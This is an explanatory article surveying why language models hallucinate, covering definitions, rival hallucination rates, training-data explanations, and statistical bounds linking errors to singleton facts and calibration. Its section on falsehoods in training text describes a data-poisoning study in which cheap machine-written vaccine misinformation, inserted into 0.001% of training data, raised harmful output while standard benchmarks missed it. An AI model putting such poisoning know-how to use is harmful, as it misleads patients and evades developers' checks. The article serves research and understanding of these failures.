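# Why language models hallucinate: the common explanations and where each falls short

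## What is a hallucination, and what must an explanation of it explain?

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by predicting how a text continues. They are mostly right on well-known matters, but they occasionally produce a made-up date, quotation or reference in the same tone as the rest of the text.

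In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots in May 2025 for the title of lead author Adam Kalai's dissertation. None of the chatbots searched the web. ChatGPT named a 2002 thesis on boosting and online algorithms. DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The real thesis dates from 2001 and has none of these titles. All three sound like the work of a machine learning researcher, so a reader has little reason to check them.

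The researchers also asked another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Because the dates differ, at least two had to be wrong, and in fact all three were, since the birthday is in autumn. The model gave these answers even though the instruction allowed it to decline.

These few queries about one man don't show how common the problem is, but newer models have made the same kind of mistake. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong expansions.

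### What counts as a hallucination

Under a strict definition, a hallucination is a confident or plausible error. A misspelling such as "Greatings" doesn't qualify, because nobody will take it for a fact about the world. Neither does a wrong answer that begins "I'm not sure, but maybe", because it warns the reader. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue for this definition in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They found that only 35% of text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 defined it this way. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done this.

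Looser definitions are common. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, defines a hallucination as any false information a model outputs. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes logical contradictions. A definition this broad covers both a slip in reasoning and an invented thesis, and there is no reason to expect the two to have the same cause.

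A fabrication is a hallucination whose content the model invented, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. A model that repeats a popular myth from its training text is hallucinating but not fabricating, because it did not invent the myth.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that in machine translation, "hallucination" first meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Work on summarisation then extended the term to any statement the source document did not support, even a true one. This led to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts text in the model's prompt. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives the example of a summary that dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2021 when the source says 2019. An extrinsic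 hallucination was originally a statement that the source neither confirmed nor contradicted. Now that people mostly question chatbots without supplying a document, the term usually means a statement that conflicts with the world or with the training data, as in the case of the three dissertations.

The training data can conflict with the facts, however. In *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests from Meta, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training data end in September 2023. At the end of 2024, someone asks it where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. In their reverse case, a document places the 2024 Games on Mars, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. That answer is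 true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

Liu and colleagues would settle such cases by requiring every test to state what counts as true, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false on those terms. In their example, a passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation may call that reply a hallucination, while someone who works on general questions may not. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. A claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" therefore means little unless it specifies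 the kind of hallucination.

Kim and colleagues add a test that bears more directly on causes, because it tries to separate missing facts from misapplied ones, which probably need different explanations. They ask the same question in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and settings but no extra hints. If any version produces the right answer, the model had the fact and misapplied it. They call this a "semantic illusion", after the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People say two, although they know it was Noah. If every version fails and none of the answers expresses doubt, they call the error a "confabulation". This second label is provisional, because another paraphrase might still produce the right answer.

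Two alternatives to "hallucination" each imply a theory of what causes the errors. "Confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients with brain damage who fill gaps in memory with false stories without intending to deceive. Applied to a language model, it implies that the model is missing knowledge. Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to truth, which implies that the same process produces true and false answers and that the true ones are right by luck. "Hallucination" is also a poor word, since a chatbot perceives nothing, but it leaves the cause open.

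### How a model is built

Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek's models receive the name DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. This is a likely reason DeepSeek-V3, in ten trials, counted two or three Ds in the name. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and found one.

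The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position it spreads probability over all the tokens that could follow, and training then shifts probability towards the one that did. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model had given to the actual token:

penalty = −log(probability of the actual next token)

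The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole sentence. No sentence is labeled true or false in this procedure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, explains that the model gets only examples of fluent language.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. After the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it tends to write a date, because dates follow such words.

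Base models are often calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they assign match how often they are right. Similarly, a weather forecaster is calibrated at the 70% level if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain. OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Its probabilities are as good as they can be, but if it has to give one date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The reader will see "15-06" but not the 1-in-365 probability the model gave it.

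Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, train it on human preferences, or let software grade its attempts. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before.

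Developers can also use post-training to encourage abstention, meaning a response that declines to answer or says "I don't know". Abstention is different from calibration, since a calibrated model may still answer every question. A model that declines every question never hallucinates, but it is useless.

### Two numbers with one name

Measuring how often a model hallucinates is harder when it can decline to answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The "hallucination rate" can then mean the share of incorrect answers among all questions or among only those the model attempted.

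Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 60 right, gets 30 wrong and declines 10. Its error rate across all the questions is 30%. But of the 40 questions it did not get right, it gave a false answer to 30, or 75%, when it could have declined. Now suppose further training teaches it more facts and makes it a little less willing to decline.

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of those not answered correctly |
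|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30% | 75% |
| After | 80 | 18 | 2 | 18% | 90% |

The model now makes far fewer false statements, but one of its two hallucination rates has gone up. Both rates are valid, but the rate over all questions depends heavily on how much the model knows, while the other isolates what it does when it lacks the answer. A user may care more about a third rate, the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which falls from 33% to 18%.

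OpenAI reports false answers as a share of all questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 hard factual questions from the firm Artificial Analysis, report them as a share of the questions a model did not get right, including those it answered partly correctly. Reporters have mixed up the two rates. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on this test, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* explained that the figure was a sign of overconfidence, not ignorance. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* instead described the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and gave the model's accuracy as 54%. By that definition, correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142%. Gemini 3 Pro gave false answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not get right, which is about 40%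 of all questions.

### What an explanation has to account for

Any account of hallucination has to explain why models invent some facts and not others. They seldom get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, but base models freely make up birthdays for obscure people. Rarity in the training text clearly explains part of this difference, but it doesn't easily explain invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations. As Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper, authors list their publications on web pages, CVs and preprint servers, so references should be well represented in the training text. A complete explanation has to cover these invented references as well as the invented birthdays.

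An explanation must also account for the model's confident tone, a separate problem that many explanations leave out. Missing knowledge explains why DeepSeek-V3 could not give the right birthday, but not why it gave a day and a month instead of writing "I don't know", especially after being told to answer only if it knew.

An explanation must also account for the differences between models that look alike. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and OpenAI's GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 gave false answers to 64% of the questions it did not get right, and GPT-5 to 81%. The spread has since grown much wider, with a rate of only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the revised question set in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). All these models predict tokens and learned from enormous collections of text, so these shared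 features cannot by themselves explain why the rates differ.

The hardest test of an explanation is whether the effect goes away when someone removes the supposed cause. If bad data are to blame, a model that learns from clean data should stop inventing things. If the cause is a lack of documents, supplying them should end the problem, and if the cause is a scoring rule that rewards guesses, a different rule should change what models do. A fall in the hallucination rate is weak evidence on its own, because a system can always lower its rate by refusing more questions. Kalai and colleagues describe a system made of a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would refuse nearly everything people ask. A test therefore also has to count the correct answers lost.

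## Do models hallucinate because their training data are bad?

Language models learn mostly from web text, and the web is full of myths, outdated information and careless mistakes. It also contains almost nothing about most of the people and papers a user might ask about. So when a chatbot makes something up, many people blame the data. Lamba and colleagues, for example, write in their survey of causes that weaknesses in the data usually show up as hallucinations.

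The argument is serious because a base model's only source of facts is its training text, and the pretraining penalty is calculated the same way for false sentences as for true ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version. Its main claims are that the training text contains falsehoods, is out of date, and contains too little about rare things. If falsehoods are to blame, models should repeat popular myths. Old text should lead to answers that used to be true, and thin coverage should lead to errors about obscure subjects.

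### Falsehoods in the training text

Mohsin and colleagues argue that errors in the training data limit how low a model's error rate can go. If 3% of the training text is false, they reason, the model's error rate cannot fall much below 3%, however much text it is trained on.

Scattered mistakes in the training data don't have to make a model hallucinate. Suppose 97 web pages give the right date for a battle and three give various wrong ones. A model that learns these proportions puts 97% of its probability on the right date, and if it always writes the most likely answer, it will be right every time. The main danger is a falsehood that people repeat more often than the truth, because such a model would repeat it too.

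*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that it can help. Lin, Hilton and Evans call this an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that is likely given the training text. GPT-3 also answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. That error comes from learning the training text too poorly, so a model that learns the text better should make fewer errors of that kind but repeat myths more often.

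The 2021 results fitted this prediction. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access did so on 94%. The 58% is generous because "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Larger models generally did worse. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but uninformative description of mirrors, while the largest gave the false answer that you get seven years of bad luck.

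To check whether odd wording had tripped up the larger models, Lin and colleagues turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. The larger models did better on these versions. The 58% still doesn't measure how often GPT-3 was truthful in general, because more than half of the questions had passed a filter that removed those GPT-3 consistently got right.

These scores are out of date. Models released soon after the test did better, though they remained far behind the person. Kalai and colleagues cite later work showing that RLHF and similar methods reduce conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Post-training doesn't change the pretraining text, so a model can be trained on a myth many times and still learn not to repeat it.

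*TruthfulQA* compared existing models, whereas Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, altered the training text on purpose. They replaced some of the text in The Pile, a public collection that developers often use for training, with false medical articles. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. That took 2,000 articles, which they generated for five dollars. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have missed the damage.

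The experiment is good evidence that false text in the training data causes false output, even in very small amounts. But the increase was modest, and the experiment used a single dataset. It also tested only falsehoods that somebody had written down, whereas DeepSeek-V3 gave Adam Kalai a false birthday without anyone having to plant one in its training data.

### Text that stops at a date

Training text stops at some date, so a model can give outdated answers. A model whose data predate an election may name the previous president. Mohsin and colleagues add that the text often contains several versions of a changing fact without clear dates, so a model can mix them up. In Bang and colleagues' example, a model made this kind of error when it placed the latest Summer Olympics in Tokyo, an answer that had once been correct.

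When an event has no earlier counterpart, a model has no old answer to repeat. *LUMOS*, a 2026 study of the open model OLMo 2, uses questions about events after 25 March 2025, which it takes as the model's cutoff. For one set of questions, its researchers put each question to three sizes of the model, 11 times each, and dropped any that drew even one correct answer. This removes questions that a model could answer by luck or inference. If a model names a winner or a death toll for one of the remaining events, it has made up the answer rather than copied an outdated fact.

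Outdated training data can only explain errors about facts that change. In 2025, the chatbots gave wrong answers about Kalai's birthday, which doesn't change, and his dissertation, which he finished in 2001.

### Too little text about rare things

The third claim has the best evidence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each of thousands of quiz questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about ten relevant documents to above 55% on questions with 10,000.

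The count was rough, because only a third of the 300 documents sampled contained enough information to answer the question. People who could see the source text did best on the rare questions, which suggests that those questions are not harder in themselves.

Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether having more relevant documents causes higher accuracy. They picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had had few.

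In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) repeated the counting more carefully, using nanochat, a family of small models trained on an open collection of 97 million educational web pages. Another language model checked whether each matching passage answered the question or only contained the right words. The larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions with more than 50 supporting pages as on questions with one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, got almost nothing right and showed no such pattern.

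One model with 1.9 billion parameters gave the exact answer to about 20% of questions whose answers were in its training collection and under 1% of questions whose answers were not. So a fact has to be in the data, but that is far from sufficient. Even models with 2.2 billion parameters missed about three quarters of the search questions whose answers were in their training collection.

Rarity also accounts for some invented references. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results against library databases. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. For 16 of the models, this formula fitted the scores best:

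quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Making the model ten times larger adds 1.48 inside the brackets, while having ten times as many works on the topic adds 0.46. By this formula, a tenfold increase in model size raises the score as much as a more than thousandfold increase in literature. Size and literature together explain 60% of the variation in scores.

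Large models still do worse on topics with few works. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Part of that gap may arise because it is hard to list ten relevant works when so few exist. The study is also correlational, and S is only a proxy for what was in the models' training data.

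Models also make fewer errors about the authorship of well-known papers. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The error score, which counts both invented and missing names, was above 98% for papers with no more than two citations. For the most cited papers, it was 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt required a list of names and gave no way to decline, so the 98% measures how little the models could recall, not how often they would invent authors if allowed to decline. Missing training text doesn't fully explain these failures, since GPT-4o could often pick the right authors from four options.

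However, frequency doesn't predict every kind of invention. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested models on matching medical phrases to their codes in SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms. How often models invented a code for a concept was almost uncorrelated (−0.04) with how often the concept appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. One possible reason is that doctors write a disease's name and not its code, so a model could know a common disease well but have rarely seen its code.

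### What cleaning the data can change

Developers already clean their training text by removing duplicate pages, spam, and pages that look unreliable or poorly written. It is hard to say whether this reduces hallucination, because few controlled experiments have trained the same model on cleaned and uncleaned versions of the same text and counted the invented facts.

The poisoning experiment suggests that removing false medical articles would prevent some false medical answers, but filters also remove facts. The nanochat collection consists of web pages chosen for their educational content, and Gu and colleagues found support in it for only 66% of the questions they took from Google searches. The unsupported questions included who sang "I ran all the way home" and who plays Gram in the soap opera *The Young and the Restless*, which are facts that an educational filter is unlikely to keep.

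Removing duplicates probably also has both good and bad effects. It makes a model less likely to learn a myth that many sites have copied, but it removes some of the repetition that helps the model learn true facts.

The other option is to add text, but more of the same kind helps little. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections and found that the same facts tended to be rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. They estimated that a collection five times larger would improve accuracy only slightly. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a more selective approach, in which the developers made factual web pages a separate part of the training mix. They wanted the base model to learn these facts early, partly because intensive training on new facts later can increase hallucination. They rely on search for rare and recent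 facts.

Better training data would not be enough to prevent hallucination if Kalai and colleagues are right that a base model trained on error-free text still makes errors, particularly about facts that appear in the text only once.

### Answers that were in no document

Bad training data explain fabrications least well. When a chatbot cites a court case that never took place, it cannot have copied the case from a law report. DeepSeek likewise made up "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", a Harvard thesis it attributed to Kalai. Removing false pages from its training data would not have prevented that error, because no page contained it.

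Training data do supply the material for hallucinated references, and Smith and colleagues saw this most clearly in the weakest models. Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* from 1971, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in its references on all 24 topics. These models had evidently learned what a reference looks like and filled in the details with whatever was common.

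*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented concepts and finds that they treat these much as they treat rare real ones. Better coverage in the training data could in principle fix errors about the rare concepts, but no amount of text will contain facts about a concept invented for a test. The correct response is "I don't recognise this concept."

That leaves the question of why a model with a gap in its knowledge fills it, when it could simply decline.

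Defenders of the data explanation can reply that common facts crowd out rare ones, as *PretrainRL* (2026) argues. Training mostly rewards a model for getting the common cases right, so the model learns to give obscure subjects the answers that fit many well-known ones. A model asked where a forgotten painter died might say Paris, because so many biographies of painters give Paris as the place of death. On this account, the model assigns a high probability to the falsehood and a low one to the truth because of the mix of texts it was trained on.

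Frequency in the training data plausibly explains which wrong answer a model gives. It explains less convincingly why the model answers at all, because "Paris" has to be more likely than both the right town and "I don't know". Frequency also doesn't explain some errors that occur when no information is missing. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes models that answer each part of a question correctly but choose the wrong name when they combine the parts.

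The studies of rare facts can't settle this question because most of them pushed the models to answer. Smith and colleagues told the models to provide only a list, and recorded one refusal across 912 combinations of model and topic. The AA-Omniscience test let models decline to answer. GPT-5 gave false answers more often than Grok 4 on that test, although their knowledge gaps were about the same size.

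## Would error-free training text be enough?

Kalai and colleagues prove that even if the training text contained no falsehoods, a base model that fits it well would still make errors. Their proof does not depend on how the model works internally.

The proof depends on the condition that the model fits the text well, because without it a model that never errs is easy to build. One such model answers "I don't know" to everything. Another outputs a random document from its error-free training text. Both do very badly at the pretraining task. The copying model gives zero probability to every document outside its training text, so it incurs an infinite penalty on the first new document. A model that matched the real distribution of language exactly would also make no errors, but learning it would take a prohibitive amount of text. The proof covers the models in between, which give some probability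 to statements they have never seen and cannot reliably tell which of them are true.

### Writing compared with checking

The proof compares writing with a task that looks easier, deciding whether a finished statement is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Half of the statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are plausible errors picked at random. A classifier can learn the rule that separates a valid statement like "There are 2 D's in LADDER" from an error like "There are 3 L's in SPELL". But no rule separates right birthdays from wrong ones, so a classifier that has never seen someone's birthday can only guess.

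A base model can act as the classifier without further training, because it gives every statement a probability. Let |V| be the number of plausible valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. (If a model wrote nothing but errors, and wrote them all equally often, each would have a probability of exactly 1/|E|.) Kalai and colleagues prove that

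err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the base model writes an error, and err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid statements that the classifier gets wrong. The last symbol, δ (delta), measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the training source produces statements above the threshold and how often the model does. If 70% of the source's statements are above the threshold but only 60% of the model's are, δ is 0.1.

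The birthday of a person the model has never read about is a good first test of the formula. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, so the classifier rejects all of them. It is right about every error and wrong about every valid statement, which makes err_iiv one half. There is one valid date, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, and δ is zero because neither the source nor the model produces anything above the threshold. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

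The general proof adds up the classifier's two kinds of mistake, accepting errors and rejecting valid statements. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if it accepts many errors, the model must also write many. It rejects valid statements that don't exceed this threshold. If the source often produces such low-probability statements, the model must do so equally often, to within δ. Valid statements can make up only a little of this output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The factor of 2 arises because each kind of mistake can occur on only half of the test statements.

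The bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small because of how the pretraining penalty works. Suppose we multiply the model's probabilities for all statements above the threshold by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. As s moves away from 1, the average penalty changes at a rate whose size is exactly δ, so δ is zero once no such adjustment lowers the penalty. In the example with 70% and 60%, a slightly larger s would lower the penalty, so training could still improve the model.

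This reasoning assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training finds it. The model doesn't have to be good, since one that gives every statement the same probability also has a δ of zero. The evidence from real models is less direct. OpenAI found that the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice answers, whereas δ concerns everything a model might write.

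The copying model avoids errors but is miscalibrated. It assigns everything it writes a probability above the threshold, but the source also produces documents the model has never seen, and it assigns those zero probability. Its δ therefore equals the share of the source's output that is missing from the training text. A model that never errs must be miscalibrated in this way whenever the classification task is hard.

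The task can also be hard because the model is too crude, even when the text contains all the necessary information. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in the same two words. If the two openings are equally common, any trigram model will write "his mind" for "her mind", or the reverse, at least half the time. Today's models don't make this mistake, but DeepSeek-V3 probably miscounted the Ds for a similar reason.

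### Facts that appear only once

To turn the bound into a number, Kalai and colleagues need to know how often a model has to write about facts it has not seen. The idea comes from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which gives the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. People post many sentences like this, so a good predictor of text should give them a fair amount of probability. This is useful when a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model makes up such sentences by itself, nearly all of them will be false.

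Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, because no rule lets a reader work them out from other facts. Sums and inequalities are systematic, meaning a model can learn the rule and apply it to numbers it has never seen. Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, and they find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic ones.

They estimate how many arbitrary facts are missing with a method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953. Suppose a small training text contains ten birthday notices, five for Einstein, three for Marie Curie, and one each for two little-known people. The Good–Turing estimate is the share of notices whose fact appears only once, here two out of ten, so it predicts about a 20% chance that the next notice will be about someone new. We can see why by removing each notice in turn and looking for the same person in the other nine,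 which fails for two of the ten notices.

This share is the singleton rate. It is a share of notices rather than people, since half of the four people in the example appear only once. Kalai and Vempala, who call such facts monofacts, proved that

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as the training set grows and as false statements outnumber true ones. If half of all lunch posts describe a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it writes.

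That theorem covered a model writing freely, with no question to answer and no option to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added both. In their version, every question has one correct answer, which chance picks from all the possible answers, independently of every other question. The training text gives this answer some of the time and "I don't know" the rest of the time. With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training then satisfies

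err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, leaving out abstentions, min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and ln is the natural logarithm.

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20%, the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third term depends heavily on the number of examples.

| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound on the error rate |
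|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 − δ |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 − δ |
| 100,000 | 0.329 | below zero |

The popular version of the result, that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear once, is therefore accurate only for very large training sets. Here N is the number of birthday statements in the training text, not the total number of tokens. With 100,000 such statements, the bound is negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees any errors, although a model with less data doesn't necessarily make fewer of them.

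Kalai and colleagues give the full proof in a supplement to the *Nature* version. Training cannot depend on an answer that is not in the training text, so the proof treats the birthdays of all the unmentioned people as if they were picked at random after training. Whatever the model has learned, its classifier is then right about these people only half the time on average, and doubling the error rate that results from them gives the share of missing facts.

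They also show that, under these assumptions, a base model need not make many more errors than the bound requires. Their example is a model that has memorized every answer in its training data. For any other question, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the source does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million examples it gets at most about 20.1% of the birthday questions wrong.

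### What the bound assumes, and where real models depart from it

Several of the assumptions make the problem easier than it really is. The training text contains no errors. It consists of questions with their answers, and each question is as common in the text as it is among users' later prompts, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Each fact can also be phrased in only one way, as when a prompt asks for a birthday in the form day-month. They expect real models to hallucinate more because none of these assumptions holds in practice.

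Other assumptions could make the bound too high. Real facts are seldom completely independent. Kalai and Vempala point out that if many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn their habits and correctly guess what they ate on a day it has not read about. Training examples are not independent draws either. When a developer removes duplicate pages, a fact that appeared only on two identical pages becomes a singleton, so the singleton rate of a cleaned collection may be a poor estimate of how much is missing from it.

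The bound is also only a minimum, and real models often make more errors than missing facts can explain. The nanochat models missed most of the search questions whose answers were in their training collection, so they must have failed to learn or recall those answers.

Invented references are another example. Few references should be singletons, because authors list them so widely, and Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for models to invent them. The theorem best known for explaining hallucination therefore doesn't explain this well-known form of it. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors may instead come from limited capacity, because a model has to fit much more than article titles into its parameters. This agrees with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models give better references.

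### Testing the singleton rate

The best test of the theory is to change the singleton rate and see whether the hallucination rate changes with it. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) first tested bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained the models on facts about films in a fixed format of actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. A model hallucinated if, for example, it named Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two*. By repeating some facts more than others, they varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100%. The hallucination rate rose with it, from about 0% to about 50%.

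The hallucination rate rose only half as fast as the singleton rate because the models also became less calibrated, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of each effect varied with the type of model and the data, so they used the theorem to predict the direction of each effect and did not try to check the inequality exactly.

Its oddest prediction is that worse calibration can mean less hallucination. An experiment tested this by keeping the singleton rate fixed and giving extra weight to about 6% of the film facts, which made the bigram models overconfident about them. In some cases, hallucination fell by half.

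They then fine-tuned four small language models on made-up biographies. In the smallest, T5-Small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although a model that trained normally kept improving. The repetition may also make the model bring up the repeated facts too often.

The same late repetition increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, although repetition early in training reduced it by 8–10%. Most chatbots have the same general design as GPT-2, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to what the method would do for them. All four models are also tiny by current standards, and fine-tuning on 10,000 biographies is very different from pretraining on the web. The test was not entirely independent of the theory, either. Miao and Kearns thank Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the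 published version names two reviewers whose initials and affiliations match Kalai's and Vempala's.

Even if poor calibration can reduce hallucination, Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough to avoid it altogether. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to even one statement outside its training text. Suppose there are at most K facts in the world and |U| unseen statements, all equally likely to be true. Any particular unseen statement then has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. So if a model innovates, the chance that it will sometimes hallucinate is at least 1 − K/|U|.

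They also bound how often a model will do so. In a world with 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, at least 90% of the probability that a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones, with 99% confidence. Nearly all unseen statements are false, so spreading probability across them doesn't help, and the model has no way to pick out the true ones to concentrate on. The result holds for any amount of training text, although a model trained on more text could generate fewer unseen statements.

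This result depends on an unusual definition of truth. Das and Srivastava, like Kalai and Vempala, count as a fact anything the source of the training text might produce. If a model learns from Wikipedia, a true statement that would never appear there counts as a hallucination. Das and Srivastava's main experiment has a similar weakness, because it tested whether generated text resembled a review, not whether what it said was true. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, generated text, and asked a person and four language models whether each result was a review. The share judged not to be reviews closely tracked the share that was new.

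The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for science, where known results make some guesses much better than others. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) instead consider a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. The ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier then lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If every candidate has an even chance of being true, the model should make one discovery per hallucination.

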